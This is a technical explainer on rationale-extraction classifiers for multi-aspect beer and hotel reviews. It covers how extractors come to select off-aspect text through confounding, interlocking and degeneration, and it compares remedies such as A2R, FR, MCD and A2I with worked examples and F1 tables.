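# Rationale extraction from multi-aspect reviews: detecting and removing spurious correlations between aspects

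## What a rationale extractor does with a multi-aspect review

A rationale extractor is a text classifier made of two networks. The first selects a few words of the input, called the rationale, and the second predicts the label from those words alone, so readers can see which words a prediction was based on. Much of the research on these classifiers uses product reviews that rate several aspects of one product, such as a beer's smell and palate (how it feels in the mouth). The ratings tend to be correlated, so an extractor trained to predict one aspect's rating may select text about another aspect.

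*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review of a gueuze, a sour Belgian beer. The model has to predict the smell rating, which is positive. The sentence on smell mentions funk, earthy aromas, grass and lemon peel. The sentence on palate starts with "similar to the aroma" and mentions more funk, sourness and citrus. The overall verdict is that the beer is "very funky and earthy" and drinks well. A person who had to justify the smell rating would point to the smell sentence. Training a model only to predict the rating does less to favor that sentence, because all three sentences predict the rating. Smell and palate are related senses, and the overall verdict takes in the smell. The model may select any of the three sentences or a mixture of them, depending on the exact statistics of the training data.

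Smell is the target aspect here, meaning the model learns to predict its rating. The palate and overall sentences are off-aspect text. A model that relies on them because they correlate with the smell label is using a cross-aspect shortcut.

### How the two networks learn together

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) proposed the framework that many later extractors modify, known as RNP after the paper's title. In RNP, a rationale should be short and should be enough on its own to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. The model is trained only on the ratings, without labels showing which words belong in the rationale.

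The extractor, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, gives every word a probability of selection. The model samples a binary mask $m$ from these probabilities, with a one for each selected word and a zero for each of the others. It then multiplies the word vectors $X$ by the mask, which blanks out the unselected words and leaves the rationale, $Z = m \odot X$. The predictor (Lei and colleagues call it the encoder) maps $Z$ to a rating. The prediction error updates both networks, so the predictor gets better at predicting from the rationales it receives, while the extractor shifts towards words that help this particular predictor. Lei and colleagues predicted the numerical rating and used squared error; later work mostly predicts a positive or negative label and uses cross-entropy.

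In information-theoretic terms, this procedure follows the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, which Chang and colleagues write as

$$\max_{m \in S} I(Y; Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z = m \odot X,$$

where $Y$ is the label and $S$ is the set of masks that are short and contiguous enough. The link to the prediction loss takes one line. Mutual information is $I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the rationale is known. The mask cannot change $H(Y)$, so maximising the mutual information means minimising $H(Y \mid Z)$, and that quantity equals the cross-entropy of the best possible predictor, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*. No term in the objective refers to the aspect that a word describes. If a palate sentence and a smell sentence predict the smell label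 equally well, they score equally well.

Without the restriction to $S$ the problem would have a useless solution, namely to select the whole review, since no part of a text carries more information about the label than all of it. Lei and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss:

$$\Omega(m) = \lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}|.$$

The first term penalises every selected word. The second penalises every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words. The masks 0011100 and 0101010 both select three words, but the first has two switches and the second has six. Chang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues after them, change the first term to $\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_t m_t - \alpha\right|$, where $N$ is the length of the text. This pulls the share of selected words towards a preset level $\alpha$ instead of towards zero. Researchers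 call that share the sparsity, somewhat confusingly, since a sparsity of 10% means that the extractor keeps one word in ten.

Chang and colleagues used a blunter method, in which the extractor scores every position in the text and selects a fixed-length block starting at the highest-scoring one. On the beer reviews, they found that the methods they compared with did much worse under the soft penalties, so they gave every method blocks of 10, 20 or 30 words. A single block cannot include separate phrases from the opening and the end of a review, so it can miss relevant text if the reviewer comes back to the smell later.

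The extractor's choice between zero and one for each word has no useful derivative, so ordinary backpropagation cannot train the extractor from the prediction loss. Several methods get around this, though none adds any information about aspects. Lei and colleagues sample a few masks per review and weight the gradient of each mask's log-probability by that mask's training loss. Liu and colleagues use Gumbel-softmax, as do Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the selection scores and returns an almost binary sample that has a gradient. Chang and colleagues use the straight-through technique, which applies the hard mask on the forward pass and uses the gradient of a smooth substitute on the backward pass. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*,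 replace the random binary choice for each word with a continuous distribution that can still return an exact zero.

### A faithful rationale from the wrong aspect

Whether the palate sentence is a bad rationale for a smell rating depends on what the rationale is for. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that many papers conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case when the stakes are high, such as when a judge reads the explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

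RNP has a form of faithfulness by construction, because the predictor never receives the unselected words and so they cannot have contributed to its output. Liu and colleagues call this guarantee the certification of exclusion. Suppose the mask leaves only the palate sentence and the predictor answers "positive smell". The rationale is accurate, because the predictor did rely on the palate sentence, but it is implausible, because no human would justify a smell rating that way. It correctly shows a flaw in what the model learned.

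Liu and colleagues give an example of this. The reviewer drank the beer in a smoky bar and could smell only "a malty cherry whiff". An RNP model trained on smell labels selected only text about the palate. It correctly predicted a positive label, so checking the predictions alone would not have revealed the problem.

The guarantee also covers only the predictor, since the extractor reads the entire review before it selects anything. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe two ways that extra information can reach the predictor. In one, the mask itself carries the label. The extractor might highlight the start of positive texts and the end of negative ones, and the predictor could then use the position and ignore the words. To test for such a signal, they trained a separate classifier on the masks without the text. For an RNP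 model on film reviews with two classes, it reached 69.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. They note that this does not prove that the predictor uses the signal, only that nothing prevents it. When an extractor and a predictor do use meaningless tokens to signal the label, this is called degeneration. Liu and colleagues give the example of an extractor that selects a dash in every negative review and in no positive one.

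In the other case, the extractor infers the rating from one span but selects a different span that will lead the predictor to the same rating. With a multi-aspect review, an extractor could in principle infer the rating from the smell sentence and then select a palate phrase of matching sentiment. The rationale would pass as faithful because the phrase is the predictor's only input, even though the smell sentence determined the rating. An off-aspect rationale is therefore a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't by itself show which part of the model is at fault.

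### The beer and hotel reviews

The usual benchmark is BeerAdvocate, a collection of about 1.5 million reviews, averaging 145 words, from the website of the same name. Reviewers rate each beer's appearance, smell (also called aroma), palate and taste, as well as the beer overall, from zero to five stars. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky released the collection in 2012 and also supplied labels for about 1,000 of the reviews, showing which aspect or aspects each sentence covers. Researchers reserve these labeled reviews for testing. Most use only appearance, smell and palate, and leave out taste, which Lei and colleagues dropped because it was still too strongly correlated with the overall rating after they had filtered the data to weaken such correlations.

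To get binary labels, researchers rescale the star ratings to between zero and one and discard the middle ratings. Bao and colleagues label ratings up to 0.4 as negative and ratings of 0.6 or more as positive. Chang and colleagues require more than 0.6 for a positive label, so they discard three-star reviews that Bao and colleagues count as positive. Most of the remaining reviews are positive under both schemes. Liu and colleagues report 202,385 positive and 12,897 negative training reviews for appearance, and they sample from the positives to balance the classes. In their annotated test set, however, only 13 of 936 reviews are negative for appearance and 20 of 805 for palate. Rationale scores on BeerAdvocate therefore reflect almost entirely positive reviews and show little about what the extractor selects from negative ones.

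HotelReview consists of TripAdvisor reviews from a dataset that Wang, Lu and Zhai published in 2010. The aspects used are location, cleanliness and service. A rating above three stars counts as positive, and one below three counts as negative. Bao and colleagues had five students mark rationales in 200 reviews per aspect, half positive and half negative. They asked the students to highlight short, coherent pieces of text that were enough to support the label, and let them flip a label they thought was incorrect.

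The beer annotators recorded what each sentence is about, whereas the students who annotated the hotel reviews marked the words that justify the rating. In the beer data, a whole sentence therefore counts as correct, including its filler. If a sentence covers both smell and taste, an extractor can select its taste words for smell without losing any score. Liu and colleagues report that the human marks cover 18.5% of the words for beer appearance, 15.6% for smell and 12.4% for palate, compared with 8.5% to 11.5% for the three hotel aspects.

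Researchers usually train a separate model for each aspect, treating each aspect as its own dataset. They do this because RNP produces only one mask per review. If a single model predicted all the ratings from that mask, the mask would have to include the evidence for all of them, without showing which words support which rating. Separate training gives each rating its own mask, but the smell model is never given the palate rating, so it has no direct information that the palate sentence belongs to a different label.

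### Measuring the overlap with human marks

Researchers check whether an extractor selects the right text by comparing the words it selects with the words that annotators marked. Rationale precision is the share of selected words that the annotators marked. Recall is the share of marked words that the extractor selected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. For example, in the ten-word review "Golden colour, smells of fresh lemon peel, tastes very crisp", the annotators mark the five words "smells of fresh lemon peel" for smell.

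| Selected words | Sparsity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lemon peel, tastes very | 40% | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.44 |
| fresh lemon | 20% | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.57 |
| tastes very crisp | 30% | 0/3 = 0 | 0/5 = 0 | 0 |
| the whole review | 100% | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0.67 |

The model that selects every word gets the best F1 but explains nothing, so F1 should be reported with sparsity. Sparsity also limits recall and F1. With 18.5% of the words marked, an appearance extractor that keeps 10% of the text cannot get a recall above 54%, or an F1 above about 70%, even if every word it selects is correct. Lei and colleagues reported precision and sparsity without recall, which hides this limit but is easy to interpret.

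Words picked at random have an expected precision equal to the share of words that the annotators marked, and selecting the entire review gives an F1 of about 31% for appearance and 22% for palate. Liu and colleagues cite earlier RNP results of 30.5% and 22.6% for models trained on the original beer reviews at 30% sparsity, which is about the same as selecting everything. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, an RNP model for appearance that selected blocks of 20 words predicted 77.7% of the validation labels correctly, but only 13.5% of its selected words were in the marked text. Random words would have had higher precision if the marked share in their data is close to the 18.5% that Liu and colleagues report. An extractor that scores below chance probably tends to select text about other aspects, rather than selecting words indiscriminately.

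Researchers disagree about what the overlap between rationales and human marks measures. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human marks can only test plausibility, because people do not know how the model reasons and mark the text they think it should have used. Liu and colleagues argue that overlap measures whether the rationale is causal, because annotators assign the label by looking at the text that causes it. That is a simplification for BeerAdvocate, where reviewers rated the smell after drinking the beer and wrote their smell and palate sentences after the same glass. It is safer to interpret low precision as showing that the extractor selects text that the annotators assigned to other aspects or to none.

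## How an aspect label becomes tied to the wrong text

An aspect label can become tied to the wrong text in two ways. Text about another aspect may already predict the label in the reviews, because beers that taste good also tend to smell good. Or the extractor may create a link that isn't in the reviews, by selecting certain tokens more often for one label than for the other. In both cases the rationale misses the words that annotators marked, but filtering the data can remove only the first kind of correlation.

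### Brand quality as a common cause

In their 2023 paper on d-separation, Liu and colleagues explain the correlation between aspects with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The review consists of comments on smell, taste and appearance, plus neutral remarks. An arrow runs from the smell text to the smell label, because they assume that whoever assigns the label relies on the smell text. No arrow runs from the taste text to the smell label. Brand quality has arrows to both texts, since a reputable brewery tends to make beer that tastes and smells good. This makes brand quality a confounder, an unobserved common cause that makes two things correlate although neither affects the other. A favourable taste comment suggests a good brand, which makes a favourable smell comment, and therefore a positive smell label, more likely.

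They put numbers on the graph. Every variable is either good (1) or bad (0), half of the brands are good, and each arrow passes on the value of its cause with probability 0.9. Let $U$ be the brand, $T$ the taste text, $S$ the smell text and $Y$ the smell label. If the taste text is positive, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 that the brand is good. The smell text is then positive with probability

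$$P(S=1 \mid T=1) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

The second product covers the bad brands that nevertheless get a positive smell comment. One more link leads to the label:

$$P(Y=1 \mid T=1) = 0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.1 = 0.756.$$

By symmetry, the same figures hold for negative taste text. Taste therefore agrees with smell in 82% of reviews. A model that reads only the taste sentence predicts the smell label correctly in 75.6% of all reviews, compared with 90% for a model that reads the smell sentence.

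The example shows that off-aspect text can predict a label well, but not why a model would select it. The smell text gives 0.53 bits of information about the label and the taste text 0.20, so the MMI criterion strongly favours the smell text. Stronger links between brand and taste would not reverse this order, because in this graph the taste text is connected to the label only through the smell text. By the data-processing inequality, it therefore cannot carry more information about the label than the smell text does. An extractor that optimises MMI perfectly would pick the taste sentence only if the length limit forced it to cut the smell text short. Liu and colleagues attribute the error to training that gets stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

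### Three sentences that predict equally well

Chang and colleagues construct a case in which even perfect optimisation doesn't help. They use the three sentences of the gueuze review, again with two values each. The smell sentence is positive half the time, and the label matches it with probability 0.9. The overall verdict matches the label with probability 0.9, because a reviewer who liked the smell tends to write a kinder summary. Positive and negative labels are equally common, so by Bayes' rule the overall verdict also predicts the label correctly with probability 0.9.

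The palate sentence depends on the other two sentences. It is positive when both are positive, negative when both are negative, and a coin toss when they disagree. Given a positive label, the smell and overall sentences are both positive with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and they disagree with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. The palate sentence is therefore positive with probability

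$$0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.18 = 0.9,$$

and Bayes' rule turns this round as before. Each of the three sentences predicts the label at exactly 0.9. If the extractor may keep one sentence, MMI has no reason to prefer the one about smell. Chang and colleagues break the tie with data from a second environment, in which positive smell sentences are slightly more common.

If the extractor can select two sentences, the same probabilities favor selecting both the smell sentence and the overall verdict. When both are positive, the label is positive with probability $0.81/0.82$, or 98.8%, compared with 90% when only one sentence is read. Reading both does not increase the share of correct predictions, since the label is equally likely to be positive or negative when they disagree. But it lowers the cross-entropy loss from 0.47 to 0.26 bits, because the model can be more confident when the sentences agree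 and less confident when they disagree. An extractor that follows MMI would therefore select both, which would improve its loss but reduce its precision.

### The two graphs disagree about the label

In the brand example, the taste sentence adds no information about the label once the smell sentence is known. The gueuze example differs because the two papers disagree about whether a label can influence text. Chang and colleagues draw an arrow from the smell label to the overall verdict. Liu and colleagues assume that the label doesn't influence any text, because for most datasets people collect the texts first, then label them without going back to edit them. They name two exceptions: images of digits that someone labels and then recolours to match the label, and time series in which earlier labels change how people collect later data.

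BeerAdvocate does not fit the collect-then-label pattern well, since the reviewer also gave the stars. The arrow that Chang and colleagues draw seems more realistic for the overall verdict, because a reviewer who has decided that the smell deserves four stars will take that into account when summing up. The arrow from smell text to smell label is doubtful in both graphs. The beer's actual smell presumably shaped both the sentence and the rating, in which case the sentence records only part of what determined the rating. A reviewer may give the smell four stars, write three uninformative words about it and describe the taste at length. The taste text would then hold some information about the smell rating that the smell text lacks, contrary to the brand example. This matters in practice because each paper derives its remedy from its graph.

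### Training can settle on the weaker text

Even where the smell sentence predicts best, the extractor may never learn to select it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, attribute this to what they call interlocking, which arises from the way the extractor and predictor adapt to each other. During training, the predictor receives only the text the extractor selects. If the extractor starts by mostly selecting the weaker of two sentences, the predictor learns to read that sentence and stays poor at reading the other. Selecting the stronger sentence then raises the loss, so the extractor returns to the weaker one, and the predictor gets still more practice on it.

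In the brand example, a predictor trained only on taste sentences reaches a loss of about 0.80 bits on them. It hasn't been trained on smell sentences, so on those even a guess of 50% gives a loss of one bit, and a confident mistake gives a higher loss. The extractor therefore keeps selecting taste sentences because that gives a lower loss, although a predictor trained on smell sentences would reach 0.47 bits.

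Yu, Zhang and colleagues also describe the problem as a game in which the two networks receive the same payoff, the negative of the loss:

| | Predictor fits the stronger sentence | Predictor fits the weaker sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor selects the stronger sentence | −1 | −10 |
| Extractor selects the weaker sentence | −20 | −2 |

The best outcome is −1, but −2 is also stable because either network would worsen the outcome by changing alone, to −10 if the extractor switches and to −20 if the predictor does.

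They prove more generally that if the predictor always adapts fully to the extractor, the loss is a concave function of the selection probabilities. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is an average of the losses on the possible selections, weighted by their probabilities, so it is a straight line in those probabilities. When the predictor adapts, the loss at each point is the lowest of many such lines, which gives a curve that bulges upwards. Such a curve has its minima at the ends, where the extractor always makes the same choice. Always choosing the weaker sentence can be one of these minima. The theorem doesn't prove that every dataset has such a trap, because a single straight line is also concave, and it leads down to the better sentence from any starting point.

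To test whether the trap occurs in practice, they first trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each BeerAdvocate review, for 10, 15 or 20 passes over the data (epochs). That sentence usually describes the beer's appearance, and it contains the marked text in only 0.5% of the test reviews for smell and 0.2% for palate. Then they trained both networks together as usual. For smell, RNP largely recovered from 10 epochs of first-sentence training, with an F1 of 61.5%, but after 20 epochs it selected the first sentence in 80.5% of reviews and its F1 was 11.0%. For palate, it did not recover even from 10 epochs (F1 of 5.5%), and after 20 it selected the first sentence in every review. Its accuracy on the palate label was then 75.6%, compared with 83.8% after a normal start, and its F1 was 0.6%, compared with 51.0%. A developer who checked only the accuracy would have seen a mediocre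 model and missed that it ignored the palate text completely.

In a second test, Yu, Zhang and colleagues started from untrained networks and put a comma or a full stop in front of each review, so that the punctuation mark matched the label in 70%, 75% or 80% of cases. All three rates are below the accuracy a model can reach from the correct text. At 80%, RNP selected the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews for smell and in all of them for palate. For palate, 75% was already enough. This is good evidence that a network can rely on a less accurate clue if it is easier to learn, though a punctuation mark in a fixed position is much easier to learn than a sentence about taste.

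The evidence from unaltered reviews is weaker. When trained on smell or palate labels, RNP selected text about the overall verdict in more than 20% of reviews throughout the first seven epochs. When trained on palate labels, it also selected smell text in more than 20% of reviews during the first six. The researchers saw no strong pattern of this kind for appearance. They interpret the early choices as a sign of interlocking, and the choices do show that the extractor selects off-aspect text from the start. Showing that these choices caused the final errors would require changing them while keeping everything else the same.

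Their remedy, A2R, comes close to doing so. It adds a second predictor that reads the whole review, with each part weighted by the extractor's selection scores. This predictor is therefore trained to some extent on text that the extractor rarely selects, and it guides the extractor, while a penalty keeps the two predictors' outputs similar. After training, only the predictor that reads the selected words is used. With the planted punctuation at 80%, A2R's F1 for palate was 43.5%, compared with 0.6% for RNP. On the unaltered reviews, A2R raised F1 from 65.9% to 70.0% for smell and from 51.0% to 58.0% for palate, but only from 72.8% to 72.9% for appearance, which fits the pattern of early choices. After 20 epochs on the first sentence, however, its F1 for palate was also 0.6%. The model still failed when they cut the link between the two predictors, so they suspect that the heavily trained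 predictor no longer passed on a useful gradient.

In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) varied the learning rates of RNP's two networks separately. Rationales were usually better when the predictor learned more slowly than the extractor, and best when its rate was about one fifth of the extractor's. A slow predictor adapts less to poor early selections. Changing the learning rates is easy to try, although the best ratio will probably differ between datasets.

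### Degeneration and mask correlation

In degeneration, the extractor's selection works as a code, such as the position of the selected words or the presence of a dash, whereas in interlocking the extractor can settle on meaningful text. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, point out that such a rationale can be a single word that explains nothing but is still enough for a correct prediction. A tight length limit favors such codes because a single token can pass on everything the extractor has inferred from the whole text.

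Real examples are often less clear-cut. In the same paper, one negative review of a beer's appearance mentions cloudiness, sediment and a washed-out yellow colour, compares the beer to swamp water, and notes that it has no head and no lacing. RNP selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and the word "no" twice. Some of these words are relevant, but "no" is uninformative without the noun it negates, and RNP left out the comparison to swamp water.

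A code of this kind can start by accident. The FR paper describes an untrained extractor that happens to select a dash in some negative reviews. The predictor learns to associate dashes with the negative label, and the extractor then gets a lower loss by selecting dashes in more negative reviews. In one review, which said that stale cereal grains dominated the smell, RNP selected only a dash and correctly predicted a negative smell label. The reviewer had used dashes to separate the aspect headings, and reviewers who like a beer can do the same.

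In 2023, Liu and colleagues described degeneration as a kind of spurious correlation, which they call mask correlation. In their graph, the smell text influences the smell label and, because the extractor reads the whole review, also influences whether the extractor selects the dash. The selection and the label therefore have a common cause, as the taste text and smell text do in the brand example. Brand quality connects taste and smell whether or not anyone trains a model, but the selection of the dash is connected to the label only through one particular extractor, and a different extractor may show no such link.

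The standard remedies give the model another view of the text. Yu, Chang and colleagues add a third network, the complement predictor, which is trained to predict the label from the words that the extractor left out. If the rationale is only a code, all the evidence remains outside it and the complement predictor does well. Their loss penalises the extractor unless the complement predictor's loss exceeds the main predictor's by a set margin. This is a sensible defence against degeneration when all of the text concerns one aspect, but with several aspects it can encourage a cross-aspect shortcut. In the brand example, a correct extractor selects the smell sentence and leaves out the taste sentence, from which the complement predictor can still get 75.6% of the labels right. The two losses then differ by about 0.33 bits. If the margin is larger than that, the extractor can reduce the penalty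 by adding the taste sentence to the rationale.

Folded Rationalization (FR) makes the extractor and the predictor share one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors. Because the extractor uses this encoder on the full review, the predictor cannot specialise entirely in the fragments it receives. Liu, Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that, in an optimal model, a token with no information about the label should leave the encoder's internal state unchanged. The predictor would then receive the same encoding for every rationale made up of such tokens, so it could not use them to tell positive from negative. However, this argument assumes that training has already reached the optimum, and the danger is that the model degenerates before then.

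### A start that favours the code

*FR* also introduced a test that forces degeneration at the start, and Liu and colleagues repeated it in 2023 for their own method, MCD, which replaces the MMI criterion. Before joint training, the extractor is trained alone to select the first token of every positive review and leave it out of every negative one. This stops once the choice matches the label in a given share of reviews, such as 75%. The extractor therefore enters joint training already signaling the label by whether it selects the first token, and the predictor only has to learn that signal. The first-sentence test in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* gives the bad start to the predictor instead.

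The test uses palate labels and the decorrelated version of BeerAdvocate, so that correlations between aspects interfere less. The table gives rationale F1 in per cent, and the last column gives RNP's accuracy on the palate label.

| Strength of the code at the start | RNP | FR | MCD | RNP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 42.7 | 63.4 | 62.6 | 83.9 |
| 70% | 10.8 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 84.1 |
| 75% | 8.8 | 51.0 | 63.1 | 87.6 |

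RNP collapses between 65% and 70%, while its accuracy rises. FR loses about 12 points over the whole range, and MCD hardly changes. FR and MCD are about equal at the weakest setting, so MCD has an advantage only when the code is strong. The 2023 paper reuses the FR paper's results for RNP and FR. The test measures how well a method recovers from degeneration, which RNP fails to do once the code is good enough. It does not measure how often degeneration occurs after an ordinary start.

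### False correlations in clean data

Removing every correlation from the reviews does not make training safe, because the extractor can create new ones. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls a pattern trivial if it is independent of the label in the dataset, so that $P(Y \mid T) = P(Y)$, where $T$ now stands for the pattern. Full stops are trivial, for example, because they occur in positive and negative reviews alike. But the predictor learns only from the text that a particular extractor $g$ selects, so the relevant probability is $P(Y \mid T, g)$. If $g$ selects full stops mainly in positive reviews, a full stop in the rationale predicts a positive label.

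They add that training makes such a link more likely. Each update of the extractor depends on both the pattern it selected and the label that pattern was meant to support, so both affect the extractor's current state. Two independent causes can become dependent once their common effect is fixed. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but once we know whether they matched, the result of one tells us the other. A trivial pattern can therefore become correlated with the label through the extractor's past updates.

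In their experiment on smell labels, a predictor trained on full reviews did very well on its training data. They then trained an extractor with only the length and continuity penalties, so that it selected about 10% of the words without regard to the label. A new predictor trained on these selections still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. To check whether the selected words contained enough sentiment to explain this accuracy, they gave the same selections to the predictor trained on full reviews, which got only about 58% right. They conclude that the new predictor had learned trivial patterns.

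The result supports a narrower claim than the theory makes. The predictor that reached 95% did not do well on the validation reviews, so much of its success came from overfitting to chance patterns in the training set. An established code, such as a dash for every negative review, would also work on new reviews if the same extractor selected the words. The 58% may also be a little low, because that predictor was trained on whole reviews rather than scattered words. The experiment does show that a predictor can reach a low training loss with almost any selection. Early in training, the extractor therefore gets little information about which words are relevant, and an accidental pattern in its selections can develop into a code.

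### Training against an attacker

A2I (Attack to Inspection and Instruction) addresses this by adding a third network, called the attacker. It has the same structure as the extractor but is trained to select words that make the predictor give the wrong label. With two labels, one round of training runs as follows.

1. The extractor and the attacker each select words from the same review, giving a rationale $Z$ and an attack selection $Z_A$.
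2. The predictor and the extractor learn from $Z$ as in RNP, with the true label as the target.
3. The predictor also learns from $Z_A$, but here its target is 50% for each label. This step changes neither the extractor nor the attacker.
4. With the other two networks held fixed, the attacker learns to select words from which the predictor will infer the opposite label, $1-Y$.

Then the next round begins. With more than two labels, the attacker is trained toward a random wrong label, and the predictor is trained to assign all labels equal probability given $Z_A$.

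Suppose the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive". Negative reviews contain full stops too, so the attacker can select one there and get a positive prediction. Step 3 then teaches the predictor to give both labels equal probability when it sees only a full stop, so the extractor no longer gains by selecting one. If the predictor instead relies on praise of the smell, the attacker will find little of it in reviews with a negative smell label, so the predictions are hard to flip. A length penalty keeps the attacker's selection about as short as a rationale. The attacker has no penalty for selecting scattered words, because trivial patterns are often scattered.

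An obvious worry is that many reviews contain both praise and criticism, so the attacker may find real evidence and teach the predictor to ignore it. Liu, Niu and colleagues work out how far this can go. Let $P_1$ be the probability that a positive piece of evidence occurs in a positive review, and $P_2$ the probability that it occurs in a negative one. The extractor submits it from positive reviews with the target "positive", and the attacker submits it from negative reviews with the target 50%. The predictor's confidence that it means "positive" then settles at

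$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}.$$

This value is at least 0.75 if the evidence is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so the predictor still labels it correctly, though with less confidence.

They see an advantage in using the attack on multi-aspect reviews. If a reviewer praises the appearance and complains about the taste, the appearance label is positive and the attacker will search for the complaint. The predictor learns to treat the complaint as neutral for appearance, which pushes the extractor towards the right aspect. However, this can only happen in reviews where the aspects have opposite sentiment, which are rare when the correlation is strong.

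The brand example gives a rough estimate of how much A2I would help. Of 1,000 reviews with a positive taste sentence, 756 have a positive smell label and 244 a negative one. If the extractor selects the taste sentence, the predictor gives a positive smell label a probability of 75.6%. The attacker can resubmit the taste sentences from the 244 reviews with a negative smell label, with a target of 50%. The probability that best fits all the examples then falls to $(756 + 122)/1{,}244$, or 70.6%. On these simple assumptions, A2I weakens a cross-aspect shortcut but is far from removing it. A2I works much better when the extractor uses a full stop as a code, because the attacker can find one in nearly every review.

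Liu and colleagues tested A2I with both RNP and FR, on the decorrelated beer reviews at three sparsity levels and on the hotel reviews at about 10% sparsity. The table shows rationale F1 in per cent before and after adding A2I.

| Aspect | Sparsity | RNP | RNP + A2I | FR | FR + A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 10% | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| | 20% | 72.1 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
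| | 30% | 65.7 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| Beer smell | 10% | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| | 20% | 49.8 | 54.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| | 30% | 52.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Beer palate | 10% | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| | 20% | 58.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 53.7 |
| | 30% | 41.5 | 43.7 | 40.1 | 44.2 |
| Hotel location | 10% | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service | 10% | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 10% | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

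A2I raises F1 in all 24 comparisons. On the beer reviews, the average gain is 4.4 points for RNP and 3.0 for FR, which already has a defence against degeneration. The largest gain is 13.6 points, for RNP on hotel service. With BERT, a pretrained language model, as the encoder, A2I raises FR's F1 at 10% sparsity from 26.4% to 33.6% for appearance, from 34.8% to 40.5% for smell and from 30.9% to 33.3% for palate. All of these BERT scores are well below those of the smaller recurrent networks in the table.

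The attacker provides a more direct check. An attacker trained alongside an ordinary RNP model, without step 3, flipped the model's predictions at a very high rate. With step 3, its success rate stayed at around 50%, roughly what one would expect if the predictor treats the attacker's selections as uninformative. The attacker could be run in the same way on an already trained extractor, without changing the model, to find which words the predictor relies on too heavily.

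Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, a small language model by current standards, had an F1 of only 15.7% to 20.6% on the three beer aspects when the prompt contained two examples. In one case, the task concerned appearance and the review described an opaque orange beer with a creamy head, but the model based its answer on the balance of the two styles, the bitter aftertaste and the verdict that it was a good beer. The model had not been trained on these labels, so neither interlocking nor a code between two networks can explain why it chose text about other aspects. Fine-tuning on the labels raised its F1 to between 50.4% and 60.2%.

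The size of A2I's gains is uncertain because all the text experiments used a single random seed, on the grounds that testing twelve settings makes up for it. The agreement between settings makes a chance result unlikely overall, but a gain of 0.2 points on hotel location or 0.9 on beer palate isn't meaningful by itself. The hotel scores for plain RNP and FR were copied from the earlier FR paper. The beer reviews were the decorrelated ones, so the gains mainly concern correlations that the extractor creates. The A2I experiments did not test whether the method also reduces cross-aspect shortcuts on the original reviews, where smell and taste ratings are more strongly correlated.

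## Detecting an extractor that relies on another aspect

### Correlations between the ratings

A developer can check how strongly the aspect ratings correlate before training anything. In the full BeerAdvocate collection, Lei and colleagues found an average correlation of 63.5% between pairs of ratings, including the overall rating. The highest was 79.1%, between taste and overall. On this scale, 0% means no linear relation and 100% means a perfect one.

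These correlations are easier to interpret as rates of agreement. If positive and negative labels are equally common for both aspects, a correlation of $\rho$ means that the two labels agree in a fraction $(1+\rho)/2$ of reviews. A correlation of 63.5% corresponds to agreement in about 82% of reviews, the same rate as for the taste and smell sentences in the brand example. A correlation of 79.1% corresponds to about 90%. The conversion is rough because Lei and colleagues correlated star ratings, not binary labels.

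An average can hide a strong correlation between two aspects, so it is better to report the whole correlation matrix. Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, do this for both the original and the filtered beer reviews. They compute the matrices from star ratings after balancing the positive and negative reviews, so the matrices describe the kind of data the model learns from. For a smell model, the aspects that correlate most with smell are the most likely sources of a shortcut. The matrix cannot show whether an extractor uses them, and it covers only what the reviewers rated, so it would miss a correlation such as people who like a beer also tending to call it cheap.

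### What filtering removes

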